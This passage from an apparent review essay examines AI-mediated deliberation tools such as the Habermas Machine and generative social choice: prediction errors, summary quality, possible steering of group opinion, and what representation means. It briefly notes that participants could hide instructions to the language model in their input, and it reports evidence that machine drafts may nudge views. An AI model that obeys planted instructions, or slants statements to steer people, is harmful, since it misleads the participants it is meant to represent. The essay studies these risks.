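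So it is surprising that these summaries scored well for contrast. Their contrasts, such as strong performances and a weak script, are between aspects of the film, not between critics. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for them anyway. Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries of 50 films themselves and found that merging reduced the suppression of minority views, especially with the LLaMA models, whose other summaries were often incomplete. A simple improvement would be to tell the writing model that 64% of critics liked the plot. This percentage is the linear pool of their judgments.

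### Predictions in place of votes

All these systems rely on a model's interpretation of what people wrote. The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to select which drafts people see, but the winner is chosen from those drafts using people's own rankings. In generative social choice, predictions also determine the final set of statements.

The predictions can be poor. Boehmer and colleagues report a relatively low correlation between the ratings GPT-4o predicted during the procedure and those it predicted for the final evaluation. Both sets were supposed to estimate the same people's opinions, so at least one must estimate them poorly.

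Errors do more harm if they mostly affect the same people. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and other researchers warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them questions when a prediction is uncertain.

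More accurate predictions would not remove every objection. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that people's preferences depend partly on the setting in which they decide. If so, someone who has not yet considered a draft may have no settled preference for a model to predict. *Habermolt* (2026), by contrast, uses AI representatives to deliberate for people, since reading, writing and returning to a discussion take time.

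People can also mislead the system by exaggerating their views, as they do when a group averages numbers, or by hiding instructions to the language model in what they write. Boehmer and colleagues list such attacks among the risks of using their method in politics. The essay on the Habermas Machine notes that the machine assumes sincere input and that its complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict.

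### Can the drafts steer the group?

A vote can only choose among the statements that were drafted. The Habermas Machine has no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse, so a slanted drafting model could limit the choice before anyone votes. *Toward building deliberative digital media* cautions that showing people a machine-written consensus may be "leading the witness", but also suggests that such statements could help diverse groups agree if the interface is well designed.

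Tessler and colleagues looked for steering in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

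These shifts could come from good arguments or from a machine that leans the same way in every group. The researchers tested whether people moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw leaned that way relative to their group's median opinion. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so the test doesn't rule out a modest effect.

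### What would it mean for a text to represent a group?

Revel and Pénigaud propose two criteria for the group's text. People should be able to recognise themselves in it, and it should reflect views they have considered in light of other people's. They don't think a group has a single will independent of the procedure used to find it, so they compare the text to a compass, which suggests directions without dictating a route.

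The experiments mostly measured whether people recognised their own views in the group statement. In the Habermas Machine's main tests, people said two-thirds of the time that the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But they could have endorsed it for other reasons, such as thinking that the process was fair. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

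People may also recognise their views in a text that isn't based on anything they wrote. In the drug-review tests, GPT-4o wrote one set of opinions about an obesity drug without seeing any reviews. These were rated 3.15 on average, compared with 2.75 for the set it wrote after reading all 80 reviews. A good guess about what patients usually think can therefore score well, even though it wouldn't change if these patients had written something else.

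Endorsement alone is therefore not enough. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine commonly argue that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. The critique stage lets people contest a statement but doesn't show them which sentence came from whom. One critic, Volpe, also objects to making consensus the goal and points out that Habermas himself did not do so. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it.

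The larger a group is, the harder it is to check whether a statement represents it, because nobody can easily compare one paragraph with 1,000 opinions. A system that seeks everyone's endorsement may also produce something short and bland. The follow-up essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time in two further rounds. People could inspect the result at every stage. But if each stage simply followed the majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 people, if they were spread as six people at each of six tables in each of six ten-table groups.

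Revel and Pénigaud oppose using such texts to make binding decisions, and the designers of the Habermas Machine and of generative social choice also intend the texts to inform decisions, not replace them. Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though the study didn't show them any AI-written statements.
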